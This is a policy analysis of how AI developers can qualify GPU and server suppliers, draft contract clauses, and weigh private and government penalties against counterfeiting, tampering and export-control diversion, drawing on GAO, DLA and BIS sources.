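Developers should qualify suppliers before anyone wants to buy from them. A Defense Department rulebook, *Provisions Governing Qualification*, defines qualification as a process "in advance of, and independent of" a purchase. Someone who has just found 500 scarce GPUs at a broker wants the broker to pass, so they are a poor judge of whether it qualifies.

The table gives five criteria that a developer could use, with ways to check each one that don't depend on the seller's word.

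| Criterion | What the supplier provides | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the chip maker | An agreement that names the products and region | Ask the maker, using contact details from its own website |
| Ownership | Its parent companies and the people who control them | Company registers, and the name on the bank account |
| Traceability | Invoices and serial numbers for a recent order, back to the maker | Ask the maker to confirm a sample of the serial numbers |
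| Audit rights | Written consent to visits, including unannounced ones | Make one visit before listing the supplier |
| Record of incidents | Past counterfeits, seizures and investigations, and how each ended | Court records, government lists and the ERAI database of suspect parts |

Vendors' references are useful only if someone contacts them. For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators invented a company and applied to join three online marketplaces for military-grade parts. One admitted the company without all the paperwork it had asked for, another accepted made-up business references, and the third rejected the application. None of them contacted the references. Comparing payment details can also reveal links between vendors. Two of the vendors that GAO later bought from had different names but gave the same contact for payment, which could mean a shared accountant or one seller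 posing as two.

The list should record which legal entity, products and sites the developer checked. Otherwise, an unchecked subsidiary could sell under its parent's approval.

Approval also has to expire. DLA audits its listed suppliers every two to five years, depending on risk, and can make random visits in between, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016). That schedule is too slow for the AI hardware market, where a supplier's owners, finances and customers can change within months. A yearly review would be a reasonable minimum, with an extra one whenever a supplier changes owners, moves its warehouse or comes under investigation.

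DLA's purchasing rules, *Subpart 9.2* (2020), explain how to remove a supplier of parts critical to the safety of aircraft and ships. A product specialist finds every open order involving the supplier and alerts the staff responsible. Engineers then decide whether to accept goods still due, and if they refuse, DLA terminates the order. The supplier receives a letter giving the reasons. An AI developer would also need to find the supplier's hardware in its own data centers, which it can do only if its asset register records who sold each machine.

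#### When listed suppliers have no stock

For semiconductors, DLA ranks sellers in three categories and buys from the highest one that makes an acceptable offer:

1. The approved maker of the part, or the maker's authorised distributors.
2. Distributors on a DLA list that can document the part's history back to the maker.
3. Suppliers on a second DLA list that sell parts without a documented history but can provide test results.

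This resembles the order of preference for defense contractors, except that DLA has already chosen the fallback sellers. In 2016 it had 39 sellers in the second category and 20 in the third. If it has to buy outside all three categories, it tests the parts itself.

Suppose a developer needs 40 replacement A100s for an older cluster, and neither Nvidia nor its authorised distributors have any left. Under DLA's approach, the developer would next try independent distributors that it has already qualified and that can show invoices tracing the chips back to Nvidia. If that failed, it would try a qualified seller that tests its stock.

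If an unlisted broker is the only option, someone outside the purchasing team should decide, because the purchasing team has a deadline to meet. The approval should cover only those 40 GPUs, and the developer should keep them out of the cluster until they pass inspection. The broker could also apply to join the list. Before an award, DLA lets an unlisted seller submit evidence that it meets the standard, so a developer facing a shortage can speed up qualification instead of skipping it.

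### Kinds of list

A developer can start with the lists that chip makers and governments already keep. These lists have different criteria, and some are of little use to a private buyer.

| List | Who decides | What an entry shows | Use to a private developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised distributors and partners | The chip maker | A formal relationship with the maker, which may include the right to sell its hardware | Best starting point for GPUs and servers |
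| Qualified products and manufacturers | The buyer, or an agency buying for others | A product or manufacturer passed tests | Good for parts with many makers, such as power supplies |
| Trusted Supplier program | US Defense Department | Secure handling of chips during design and production | Little, outside government work |
| Approved and authorised chip designers | BIS | The designer is a low diversion risk | Mainly for developers that design chips |
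| Chinese procurement list | Chinese government | The government favours the product for state purchases | Mainly for state buyers in China |

#### The maker's own distributors and partners

An authorised distributor gets its stock directly from the maker, so each part has a short ownership history that the maker can confirm. "Partner" is a looser term, because a company can be a chip maker's partner for cloud services, software or consulting without the right to resell hardware. A developer should therefore ask what the partnership covers.

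Independent distributors buy wherever they can and need closer examination than authorised ones. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) lists separate anti-counterfeiting standards from the standards body SAE International, AS6496A for authorised distributors and AS6081A for independent ones. A third standard, AS5553E, is for companies that build or use electronics. A developer could ask for evidence that a supplier follows the right standard before paying for its own audit.

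#### Qualified products and manufacturers

A qualified products list names individual products that have passed tests, while a qualified manufacturers list names companies whose production methods have passed. The SL5 draft calls for developers to keep similar lists. An accelerator list would be very short and would not narrow the choice much. Lists would be more useful for fans, cables, storage drives and voltage regulators, which come from many companies and are easier to fake.

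#### The Trusted Supplier program

The Pentagon's program gives the most attention to tampering. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) runs it to protect the integrity and confidentiality of chips during design and manufacturing (DMEA, *Trusted Supplier Program*). Accreditation also provides an assured chain of custody and prevents deliberate or accidental modification, according to a National Defense Industrial Association briefing (NDIA 2024). The program began in 2003 as the Trusted Foundry program, a joint effort with the National Security Agency. By October 2023 it had accredited 51 companies, three universities and four government organizations (NDIA 2023).

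Military buyers need accredited suppliers only for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use, according to the policy quoted in Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense Expands Mercury Systems Trusted Supplier Accreditation* (2017). The requirement doesn't cover ordinary GPUs, even if the Pentagon buys them.

Private companies can't use the program for their own products, but they can buy from some of the same factories. SkyWater, an American foundry, has accreditation for all its operations, and its chief executive told Defense and Munitions in *SkyWater Technology* that commercial customers also benefit from its security. GlobalFoundries runs separate commercial and trusted production flows, so its commercial customers may not get the same protection. Neither foundry helps developers source leading accelerators. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the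 most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018, and Nvidia uses other foundries.

#### Chip designers that BIS recognises

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created its lists because a foundry can't easily tell how powerful a customer's chip will be. A customer could order a chip that appears to fall below the export limits, then have another company package it into a product that exceeds them. A BIS (2025) rule therefore presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is "approved" or "authorised", or if a reliable packager confirms that the finished product has few enough transistors.

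Approved designers have passed a US government review of their export record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. BIS also approved about two dozen packaging and testing companies.

Authorised designers qualify under general criteria. They must be based in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, and must give the foundry information that it passes to BIS every quarter. Neither they nor their ultimate parent can be based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Since 13 April 2026 they must also have applied for approval, and they lose the status 180 days after applying unless BIS approves the application. A designer that applied on 13 April and was not approved would have lost the status on 10 October. The November 2026 rule narrowed the options further.

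The lists matter to a developer that wants its own chip, because a foundry may need a licence to supply an unrecognised designer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the original list. An unlisted developer might be able to work through a listed designer such as Broadcom. The lists add little for a developer that buys finished GPUs, because it already knows who designed them, such as Nvidia for the H100. It needs to know who has owned the particular GPU on offer.

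Some BIS procedures are still worth copying. Approved companies must promptly report material changes, and BIS can suspend or remove them. Foundries complete a form for authorised designers with questions about whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying, and an unexplained "yes" to either is a red flag.

#### China's procurement list

China uses a list to steer demand towards domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the government had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to a list that guides purchases by state bodies and state-owned companies. The current version does not appear to be public, so it is unclear which chips it includes or how a chipmaker qualifies.

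This kind of list may reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but the maker's nationality doesn't show whether a particular unit is new, genuine or unaltered. Other governments may also reject the list's approvals. For example, a company outside China that bought Huawei's Ascend chips because they were on a Chinese list would still risk breaching General Prohibition 10.

### Evidence that the sales channel matters

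GAO made undercover purchases through an invented company. After joining two of the marketplaces, the company asked for quotes on 16 parts and heard from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. Among the cheapest vendors for each part, investigators chose the first that gave enough information to complete a purchase. They asked for new parts in original packaging.

| What GAO asked for | Parts bought | Result |
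|---|---|---|
| Real but obsolete or rare parts | 7 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Real parts with a date code later than the end of production | 5 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Part numbers that do not exist | 4 | Vendors supplied all four |

An independent laboratory examined the first 12 parts and found signs that someone had re-marked them. A solvent revealed a different manufacturer's name under the printed label on one part. All seven of the obsolete or rare parts passed a soldering test, and most had the right dimensions, so a buyer who made only those checks would have accepted most of them.

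GAO's result of 16 out of 16 exaggerates the general risk. GAO chose the cheapest offers for parts that were hard or impossible to find, and warned that its sample could not show how common counterfeits are. The purchases show that some open marketplaces were very unsafe, but because GAO bought nothing from authorised distributors, they don't show how much safer an approved seller would have been.

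When defense contractors' reports of suspect counterfeits name a supplier, it is usually an independent distributor. In a 2016 study, GAO examined 526 such reports from fiscal years 2011 to 2015 in the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database. GIDEP staff classified 88% of the 319 suppliers named in them as independent distributors and 10% as mid-level manufacturers. Supporters of authorised sourcing would expect this pattern, but the figures don't give a counterfeit rate for each channel, because 230 of the reports named no supplier and nobody knows what share of all parts came from independents.

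The number of reports fell over the same period, and officials attributed the drop partly to stricter selection of independent distributors. The breakdown by who filed the reports gives some reason to doubt that explanation.

| Fiscal year | All reports | From independent distributors | From test laboratories | From original equipment manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 261 | 152 | 72 | 27 |
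| 2012 | 126 | 15 | 0 | 76 |
| 2013 | 52 | 16 | 0 | 26 |
| 2014 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| 2015 | 43 | 14 | 0 | 24 |

Nearly all of the fall in reports came before the Defense Department issued its detection clause in 2014 and its sourcing clause in 2016. The 2011 total was also unusually high because companies could briefly file reports without naming a supplier. The number of reports from original equipment manufacturers, which buy parts to build into products, was almost the same in 2015 as in 2011. Agencies were also failing to report. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) filed only nine reports in five years, despite its central role in buying parts.

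ERAI's database received more than 4,000 reports between 2011 and 2015, over seven times as many as GIDEP. *Counterfeit Part Reporting Trends* (2013) noted that ERAI's data did not support the idea that the threat was shrinking. Better sourcing may well have helped defense contractors, but the fall in GIDEP reports is weak evidence that it did.

There appears to be no newer public count by type of seller. ERAI's annual reports show who reported each part, but a distributor that files a report may have caught a fake sold by someone else. The number of reported parts fell from 1,055 in 2024 to 748 in 2025, the latest total, but the 2024 figure included a single batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies, as Akhoundov explains in *2024 Annual Report*. Without that batch, the drop was 7.4%.

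The same reports show that parts still in production are targets too. They made up about 36% of the parts reported in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. According to Akhoundov, the connector maker Omnetics learned that distributors in China were offering more of its products than it had ever made. Authorised sellers might have been able to supply many of the parts still in production, so buyers took an avoidable risk.

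#### What the data cannot show about AI accelerators

GAO bought small components such as voltage regulators and memory chips, most of them rare or out of production. A counterfeiter can re-mark such a part cheaply, and the buyer may not notice until the part fails. By contrast, a data center GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars and has to run demanding software from the first day. None of the published counts gives a figure for AI accelerators, and calculating a counterfeit rate would also require knowing how many were sold through each channel.

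AI parts may be harder to counterfeit, as Akhoundov suggests, but complexity doesn't always deter counterfeiters. Programmable logic chips, which are also complex and can be expensive, were the most frequently reported type in 2025, and Xilinx, which AMD owns, was the most frequently reported brand.

The evidence for using authorised sellers is therefore stronger for the small parts inside a server than for its GPUs. For GPUs, the main argument is that a unit that has passed directly from Nvidia to an authorised seller has had fewer owners who could have worn it out, relabelled it or swapped it.

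### Four ways a list can fail

An insider can misuse an approved supplier's reputation. Supermicro would have qualified for almost any developer's list while, according to prosecutors, a co-founder was helping to divert its servers. Developers check a company's ownership, records and procedures before listing it, but a senior employee who knows the procedures can work around them. A developer can reduce this risk by asking the chip maker to confirm serial numbers directly, so that the supplier doesn't control all the evidence.

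A supplier may also become suspect after it qualifies, as Megaspeed did while it was an official Nvidia cloud partner. A developer that qualified Megaspeed in 2023 and followed DLA's slowest audit cycle would not have had to audit it again until 2028. Even yearly reviews might have missed the problem, since Nvidia's "no sell" list is private. Developers could ask chip makers to tell them when a partner loses its status. Chip makers may resist for legal reasons, but a notice saying only that a company is no longer authorised would reveal little about an investigation.

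Unlisted sub-suppliers are harder to deal with, because a reputable distributor can buy from a company the developer has never heard of and may not want to identify it. When ERAI asks sellers of reported counterfeits where they got the parts, 32% won't say, according to an interview in SMT007 Magazine (2024). GAO found a similar gap in GIDEP. After the Air Force barred a subcontractor for supplying counterfeits, the related reports named only the distributor that had resold the parts, so other buyers could not check whether their own distributors used the same source.

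Listing the distributor doesn't solve this unless the distributor documents the source of each batch. The Defense Logistics Agency asks for that evidence with individual sales, which is more useful than a promise made once at qualification. Flow-down contract terms can extend the duty to sub-suppliers, but four of the seven defense contractors that the Government Accountability Office interviewed had met resistance from subcontractors that thought the counterfeit rules didn't apply to them.

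Finally, a list can have too few suppliers to meet a buyer's needs during a shortage. Smith, of ERAI, notes in *2024 Numbers Crunch* that buyers who face long waits and pressure from customers turn to unfamiliar sellers online. Counterfeiters respond quickly to shortages. ERAI recorded 165 suspect capacitors, simple components found on every circuit board, during the shortage of 2019, but only six in 2024. Shortages may now be returning. In June 2026, executives from three electronics companies discussed a new "era of allocation", in which makers ration their products, at CALCE's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026).

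A developer with only one approved GPU seller will probably buy from an unapproved one the first time that seller runs out. Qualifying several sellers in advance costs more, but it makes such exceptions rarer and ensures they get proper attention. For safety-critical parts, the US Defense Logistics Agency suggests splitting orders between approved sources, partly because a source needs a new engineering review after more than three years without an order.

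### Counterfeits, tampering and diversion

Approved-vendor lists are most useful against counterfeits. They keep out anonymous sellers who can profit from a single fake and disappear, and they favour companies with a reputation and future sales to lose. Some risk remains, because an authorised distributor can accept a customer's return without noticing that someone has swapped the product for a fake.

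When tampering happens upstream, at a factory or a supplier's warehouse, an honest supplier may not know that its product has changed. Buyers can make tampering harder by checking, during qualification, who has access to the firmware, how the supplier seals its shipments and whether it keeps test records. But a state that can recruit an employee at an approved server maker will probably prefer that company to an unknown broker, because the server maker's products go to more valuable customers and arouse less suspicion.

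A developer that uses an approved-vendor list to buy new hardware only from authorised sellers is unlikely to receive smuggled GPUs, which helps it avoid violating General Prohibition 10. However, the list does not stop a buyer from diverting its own purchases. Preventing this requires separate checks on customers, including anyone who takes a developer's retired machines.

### Costs for competition and small suppliers

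A supplier pays for qualification before it knows whether it will sell anything. It has to prepare records, host auditors and perhaps buy test equipment. A large distributor can spread the cost over thousands of orders, while a small one may decide not to apply. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost to small suppliers in defense or AI.

Strict rules can also drive away good suppliers. Some defense contractors told GAO that commercial companies they considered low-risk might stop selling to the government because complying would cost more than the sales were worth. The largest AI developers are less likely to have this problem, since few suppliers would turn down their orders. But a startup buying 200 GPUs may get no replies if it sends each seller a 60-page questionnaire.

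Another drawback of excluding every independent distributor is that they catch many counterfeits, even though they also sell many of the reported ones. Independents filed 207 of the 526 GIDEP reports in GAO's study, although most of those date from 2011, and about 48% of ERAI's reports in 2025. Some have good laboratories and years of experience with fakes, which a developer might need when it has to repair a discontinued machine.

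DLA periodically advertises for new suppliers, and one of its senior officials told GAO that its short lists still allowed enough competition. AI developers could also advertise periodically, and could accept a recent independent audit in place of their own so that a small distributor doesn't have to pay for a separate audit for each customer. They should not require the chip maker's authorisation for every purchase. If all the large developers required it, Nvidia could shut a reseller out of most of the market by ending its authorisation, even if the reseller's hardware was genuine and its records were in order.

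## Contract terms and penalties

A developer's contract with each supplier on its approved-vendor list has to set out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and what happens if it doesn't. The SL5 draft asks developers to put security terms into their contracts and subcontracts but leaves the wording to them.

A developer that doesn't negotiate usually gets the seller's terms. Nvidia, for instance, sells under standard terms supplied with the order acknowledgement unless the two sides have signed their own agreement, according to its data sheets. Sellers' terms commonly limit liability to the price of the goods and exclude lost business, which can be the larger loss for an AI developer.

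### The clauses and what each achieves

Most clauses in the table bind the supplier. The end-user certificate and the limits on resale and relocation often bind the developer too, because its supplier needs them for export checks.

| Clause | What it should require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty of authenticity | New, unaltered parts from the named maker | The buyer has to find the fault in time |
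| Warranty of title | Full ownership, no lender's claim, and lawful earlier sales and exports | Worth little if the supplier has vanished |
| Traceability records | Serial numbers and invoices back to the maker, before payment | Forgery |
| Flow-down | The same duties for sub-suppliers | The developer usually can't sue a company it has no contract with |
| Audit and inspection | Unannounced visits, with the developer choosing the auditor and the machines | No effect unless the developer uses it |
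| End-user certificate | A signed statement of who will run the hardware, where and for what | Depends on the signer's honesty |
| Resale ban | No sale or lease without written consent | Binds only the company that signed |
| Relocation notice | 30 days' warning before a machine changes site | A smuggler won't send one |
| Replacement | Genuine hardware by a fixed date, at the supplier's cost | Slow during a shortage |
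| Indemnity | Cover for legal costs, seizures and other parties' claims | Can't transfer criminal liability |
| Liquidated damages | A sum fixed in advance for each breach | Courts reject excessive sums |
| Suspension and termination | A right to stop payments and orders on reasonable suspicion | Leaves the developer short of computing power |

#### Authenticity, title and records

A warranty of authenticity makes the supplier responsible for a counterfeit even if the supplier also believed the chip was real. A worn H100 sold as new is still a "genuine Nvidia product", so the warranty should also rule out used parts, altered boards and firmware that the maker didn't sign.

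In most US sales, the Uniform Commercial Code implies a warranty of good title. That warranty doesn't clearly cover a server's export history, so the developer should ask for a separate one that does. A buyer usually has four years from delivery to bring a claim, whether or not it has noticed the fault, unless the warranty expressly covers future performance. A buyer worried about hidden tampering would want the warranty to include future performance.

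The best time to get serial numbers and invoices is before paying, when the supplier has the most reason to cooperate. A private contract can reuse the defense sourcing clause's language for tracing a part to its maker and leave out the clause's exemption for original manufacturers.

#### Flow-down in practice

Suppose a developer buys servers from an integrator. The integrator gets its power supplies from a distributor, which bought relabelled voltage regulators from a broker. The developer has a contract only with the integrator. A flow-down clause requires the integrator to impose the developer's terms on the distributor, and the distributor to impose them on the broker.

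The clause should name the parts it covers, require the integrator to hand over copies of the signed terms, and keep the integrator liable for its sub-suppliers' failures, whether or not they signed. The liability is probably the most useful part, because it gives the integrator a financial reason to avoid the broker. The chain of signed terms will usually stop at companies such as Nvidia and Samsung, which are unlikely to accept terms written by their customer's customer.

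BIS has penalised a company for transfers that others made. In January 2026 it fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million because Exyte's Chinese affiliate had arranged for a local distributor to supply about $2.85 million of parts to a restricted chip factory. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* notes that the distributor was unaffiliated with Exyte. The maximum fine was $5.7 million, and Exyte probably paid less because it had reported itself. A developer can only report itself if it learns of a diversion early, so its contracts should require suppliers to report suspected diversion within a few days.

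#### Limits on where the hardware goes

An end-user certificate doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie, as the Department of Justice's account of the Supermicro case illustrates. But it prevents the signer from later claiming a misunderstanding, and it lets prosecutors charge a signer who lied with making a false statement.

Since March 2024, Article 12g of EU Regulation 833/2014 has required EU exporters of certain goods, including many processors, to include a contract term forbidding re-export to Russia. Sales to partner countries such as the United States and Japan are exempt. The contract must contain adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority.

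Besides banning re-export to Russia, the European Commission's template clause requires the buyer to make its best efforts to stop resellers further down the chain from undermining the ban, and to set up a way of monitoring them. If the buyer breaches the clause, the seller can end the contract and claim a percentage of its value, but the Commission left the percentage blank. A developer could adapt the template by replacing Russia with every destination that its export authorisation excludes.

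Requiring written consent for resale is more practical than forbidding it outright, because developers have honest reasons to sell, such as retiring old machines, and lenders need to be able to sell their collateral. Resale limits are harder to enforce against later owners. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company can't use its patents to enforce resale limits on goods it has sold. The seller therefore has to rely on the contract, which generally doesn't bind a third party who never signed it.

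Nvidia's new terms will require neoclouds outside the United States to install its location-checking software. The company also plans physical inspections after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

#### Replacement, indemnity and exit

Replacement is often worth more to a developer than a refund, which may not buy the same hardware during a shortage. The contract should set a deadline for replacement and let the developer buy elsewhere at the supplier's expense if the supplier misses it. A developer that rents hardware should ask for equivalent capacity from another site.

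An indemnity should be exempt from the contract's general cap on liability. Otherwise, a supplier that delivered $7 million of smuggled servers might owe no more than $7 million, even if authorities seized the servers, stopping a far more expensive training run.

The right to suspend payment also matters if General Prohibition 10 bars a developer from paying for smuggled hardware. Without that right in the contract, the supplier could still claim the money.

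### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning about penalties in 1968. Someone who cares only about money will break a rule if the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. A penalty therefore deters only if:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance of being caught and made to pay, F is the penalty and G is the gain.

Suppose a developer orders 27 servers from an integrator for $7.6 million, for delivery to a leased site abroad. A broker offers the integrator 50% more. The integrator could sell the servers to the broker, tell the developer that customs has delayed the shipment, and fill the order later from another batch. Its gain would be half of $7.6 million, or $3.8 million. If it had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed:

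$3.8 million ÷ 0.10 = $38 million

This is five times the value of the contract. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of being caught.

| Chance of being caught and paying | Penalty needed | Multiple of contract value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $76 million | 10 |
| 10% | $38 million | 5 |
| 25% | $15.2 million | 2 |
| 50% | $7.6 million | 1 |
| 100% | $3.8 million | 0.5 |

The formula assumes that the integrator keeps its profit even when it is caught. If it has to give the profit up, the penalty needed at a 10% chance of detection falls to $34.2 million, because the integrator gains only in the other 90% of cases. If the authorities also seize the servers, the integrator loses another $7.6 million and the penalty needed falls to $26.6 million, which is still three and a half times the contract value.

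Raising p reduces the penalty needed, and may also deter more than the formula implies. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found stronger evidence that certain punishment deters than that severe punishment does. Most of that research is about ordinary crime, so it may not fully apply to companies that trade in servers.

### Why private penalties seldom reach that level

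Courts in common-law countries won't enforce a payment for breach of contract that exists mainly to punish. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the payment was out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Singapore's highest court rejected this broader test in 2020 and still asks whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the likely loss. The Uniform Commercial Code likewise requires the amount to be reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm.

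The developer's likely loss in the example is much smaller than $38 million. The 27 servers hold 216 GPUs. Renting substitutes for 90 days at $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost about $1.2 million, and buying replacements at a 20% higher price would add $1.5 million. A developer could use these figures to defend a $2.7 million clause, but that amount would not deter the integrator even if it were certain to be caught.

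English law makes it easier to argue for a higher sum because a developer has a legitimate interest in staying out of a smuggling investigation, but five times the price would still be hard to justify.

Penalties can also be hard to collect. Many of the buyers in the smuggling cases were shell companies, which could agree to any penalty because they had no assets to pay it with. Even a supplier that has assets may be in a country where enforcing a US judgment takes years.

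The developer must also discover the breach. The integrator's story about customs is plausible, and the developer eventually receives 27 genuine servers. It would discover the substitution only if it had recorded the original batch's serial numbers and compared them with those of the servers that arrived. A contract that fixes the serial numbers before shipment and requires an explanation for every substitution would therefore protect the developer more than a larger penalty would.

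### Deposits, guarantees and future orders

A developer can make a penalty easier to collect by securing the money in advance.

- **Deposit.** The supplier leaves money with a neutral third party until delivery. A deposit of 10% of the price would be $760,000 in the example, far below the $3.8 million gain, so it couldn't deter the integrator alone.
- **Standby letter of credit.** A bank promises to pay the developer when it presents the documents named in the letter, such as an auditor's statement that servers are missing. The developer doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. An ordinary documentary letter of credit works differently, because it pays the seller when the seller presents shipping papers, and a bank that checks only papers can pay against forged ones.
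- **Parent guarantee.** The supplier's parent company agrees to pay if the supplier can't. The developer has to check the parent's accounts, since the parent may be a shell too.
- **Staged delivery.** The developer orders nine servers at a time and pays for the next nine only once the last batch is running. The most the integrator can gain from one batch is then about $1.3 million, and it has to repeat the deception three times to gain the full amount.

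The first three cost the supplier money, which it will probably add to the price, and they don't help the developer discover a breach. Staged delivery does help with that, but it works poorly for a training cluster because the developer may need all the machines at once.

Losing future business can be the largest private sanction. Suppose the integrator sells the developer $200 million of servers a year and keeps 8% as profit. Three years of lost orders would cost it $48 million, more than the $38 million that the formula requires. The limits on liquidated damages also don't apply, because a buyer can stop placing orders without asking a court to enforce a penalty.

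The threat of losing future orders works only on suppliers that expect to stay in business, not on a shell company set up for one purchase. And if a developer drops every supplier that has a problem, the others will learn to hide theirs. The developer could instead promise to keep buying from a supplier that reports a diversion promptly and helps trace the servers.

### Public penalties under the same formula

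Governments can impose penalties that no private contract could. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists the maximum civil penalty for each violation of the export rules as $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*.

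For the 27 servers, the maximum penalty of twice the transaction value is $15.2 million, which deters only if the chance of being caught and paying exceeds 25%. If BIS used the $11.4 million resale price as the transaction value, the maximum would be $22.8 million and the threshold would fall to about 17%.

David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that current penalties are too low "to punish and deter bad actors". In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) compared them with the maximum penalty for arms exports, which is about $1.2 million per violation. This comparison is useful for cheap parts, but for a large server order, a penalty of twice the order's value is already far more than $1.2 million.

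A House bill would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). The maximum for the 27 servers would then be $30.4 million, and the threshold would fall to 12.5%. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *H.R. 5853*), but it does not appear to have become law.

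#### Settlements with large companies

BIS has imposed the maximum civil penalty, twice the value of the goods, at least once. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping roughly $126 million of goods to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea. If the company made a 30% profit on those goods, it gained about $38 million, and the $252 million penalty would be enough to deter it if the chance of being caught were above 15%. The civil maximum therefore deters manufacturers with ordinary margins more effectively than smugglers who can add 50% to the price.

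The settlement also required two compliance audits and included a three-year export ban. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* explains that BIS suspended the ban for as long as the company pays the fine and completes the audits. For a business that depends on exports, the threat of a ban is probably worse than the fine. Private contracts can similarly make continued orders depend on passing an audit.

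#### Export bans and the Entity List

A denial order bars a company from taking part in any transaction covered by the US export rules, and bars others from export transactions with it. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company, and can then renew it. A person convicted of certain crimes can lose export privileges for ten years.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). US agents had inspected Megaspeed 17 months earlier. Listing hurts a company that runs data centers and needs new chips every year. Smugglers who use shell companies can get around a listing by registering a new name, although the red flags for new customers make that somewhat harder.

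Developers need contract terms that let them cancel an order and recover their prepayment if BIS lists or bans the supplier partway through.

#### Prison

A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The fine adds little to the formula, but prison changes it because the owner of a shell company must serve the sentence personally. Prison time is also hard to convert into dollars. A broker who would accept a 10% risk of losing $15 million of someone else's money might refuse a 10% risk of ten years in prison.

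The threat is weaker for people whom US authorities can't reach, such as Chang in the Supermicro case.

### What BIS's resources suggest about the chance of being caught

The closest thing to an estimate of p is Epoch AI's middle assumption that 25% of chip diversion is detected. In the example, the maximum civil penalty also starts to deter at 25%, but the two figures aren't equivalent. Epoch AI counted a case as detected if it appeared in court papers or the press, and many of those cases have not led to a penalty.

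BIS's resources give some indirect evidence. According to an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), BIS had 11 officers stationed abroad in 2025, some covering several countries, and its target was 30. The amendment also cited more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries, which covered every kind of controlled product.

Peters testified that BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and that its resources were "spread thin". CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), a commentary, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million for 2025, perhaps because it counts other agencies or a different period. The alleged Supermicro scheme alone involved at least 20 times either amount.

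Congress gave BIS another $44 million, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the export control workforce. New investigators won't raise p immediately, because cases take years. Government training and outreach to exporters have slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). That could lower p, since an exporter that can't recognise a suspicious order won't report it.

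Total penalties give a rough check on p × F without separate estimates of p and F. In fiscal 2025, BIS's enforcement work led to $192 million in penalties and $81 million in criminal forfeitures for all controlled goods. The 232-server order implies a price of around $33,000 per chip, so the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate were worth about $15 billion. A 50% premium would have earned the smugglers nearly $8 billion. Even if BIS had collected that combined $273 million in each of three years, all of it from chip smugglers, the total would have been about a tenth of their gain. More penalties for those years will follow, and the estimate leaves out prison, but the gap is too wide for fines alone to have made smuggling unprofitable.

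### Rewards for informants

Informants can raise the chance of detection, p, without more inspectors. In the Singapore fraud case, police arrested three people over $390 million of servers after an anonymous tip, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Outsiders have also found large violations. The chip manufacturer TSMC made more than 2.9 million AI chip dies that reached Huawei through front companies, and this was discovered only after an independent firm took apart a Huawei chip.

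The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants, including foreign nationals, 10% to 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. The bill passed the Senate unanimously in 2026, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mike Rounds). The House does not appear to have voted on it.

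In the example, an informant would earn between $1.5 million and $4.6 million from a full $15.2 million fine. Any warehouse worker who sees the servers leave could become an informant, and the integrator couldn't afford to outbid the upper figure, which is more than its entire gain.

Rewards for reporting violations depend on the violator paying its fine. IAPS acknowledges that small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia may be unable to pay, and that BIS has difficulty enforcing penalties on companies with no US presence. An employee of a shell company would therefore have little to gain by reporting it. Rewards are more promising for server makers and large distributors, which have US assets and staff who see the orders.

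Businesses have objected to earlier reward programs because they feared false reports and employees bypassing internal channels. In response, IAPS cites evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose program the bill copies. Three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to raise the matter internally. An objection that is harder to answer is that BIS already struggles to follow up on its leads, as the two-year delay after the tip about English's company suggests.

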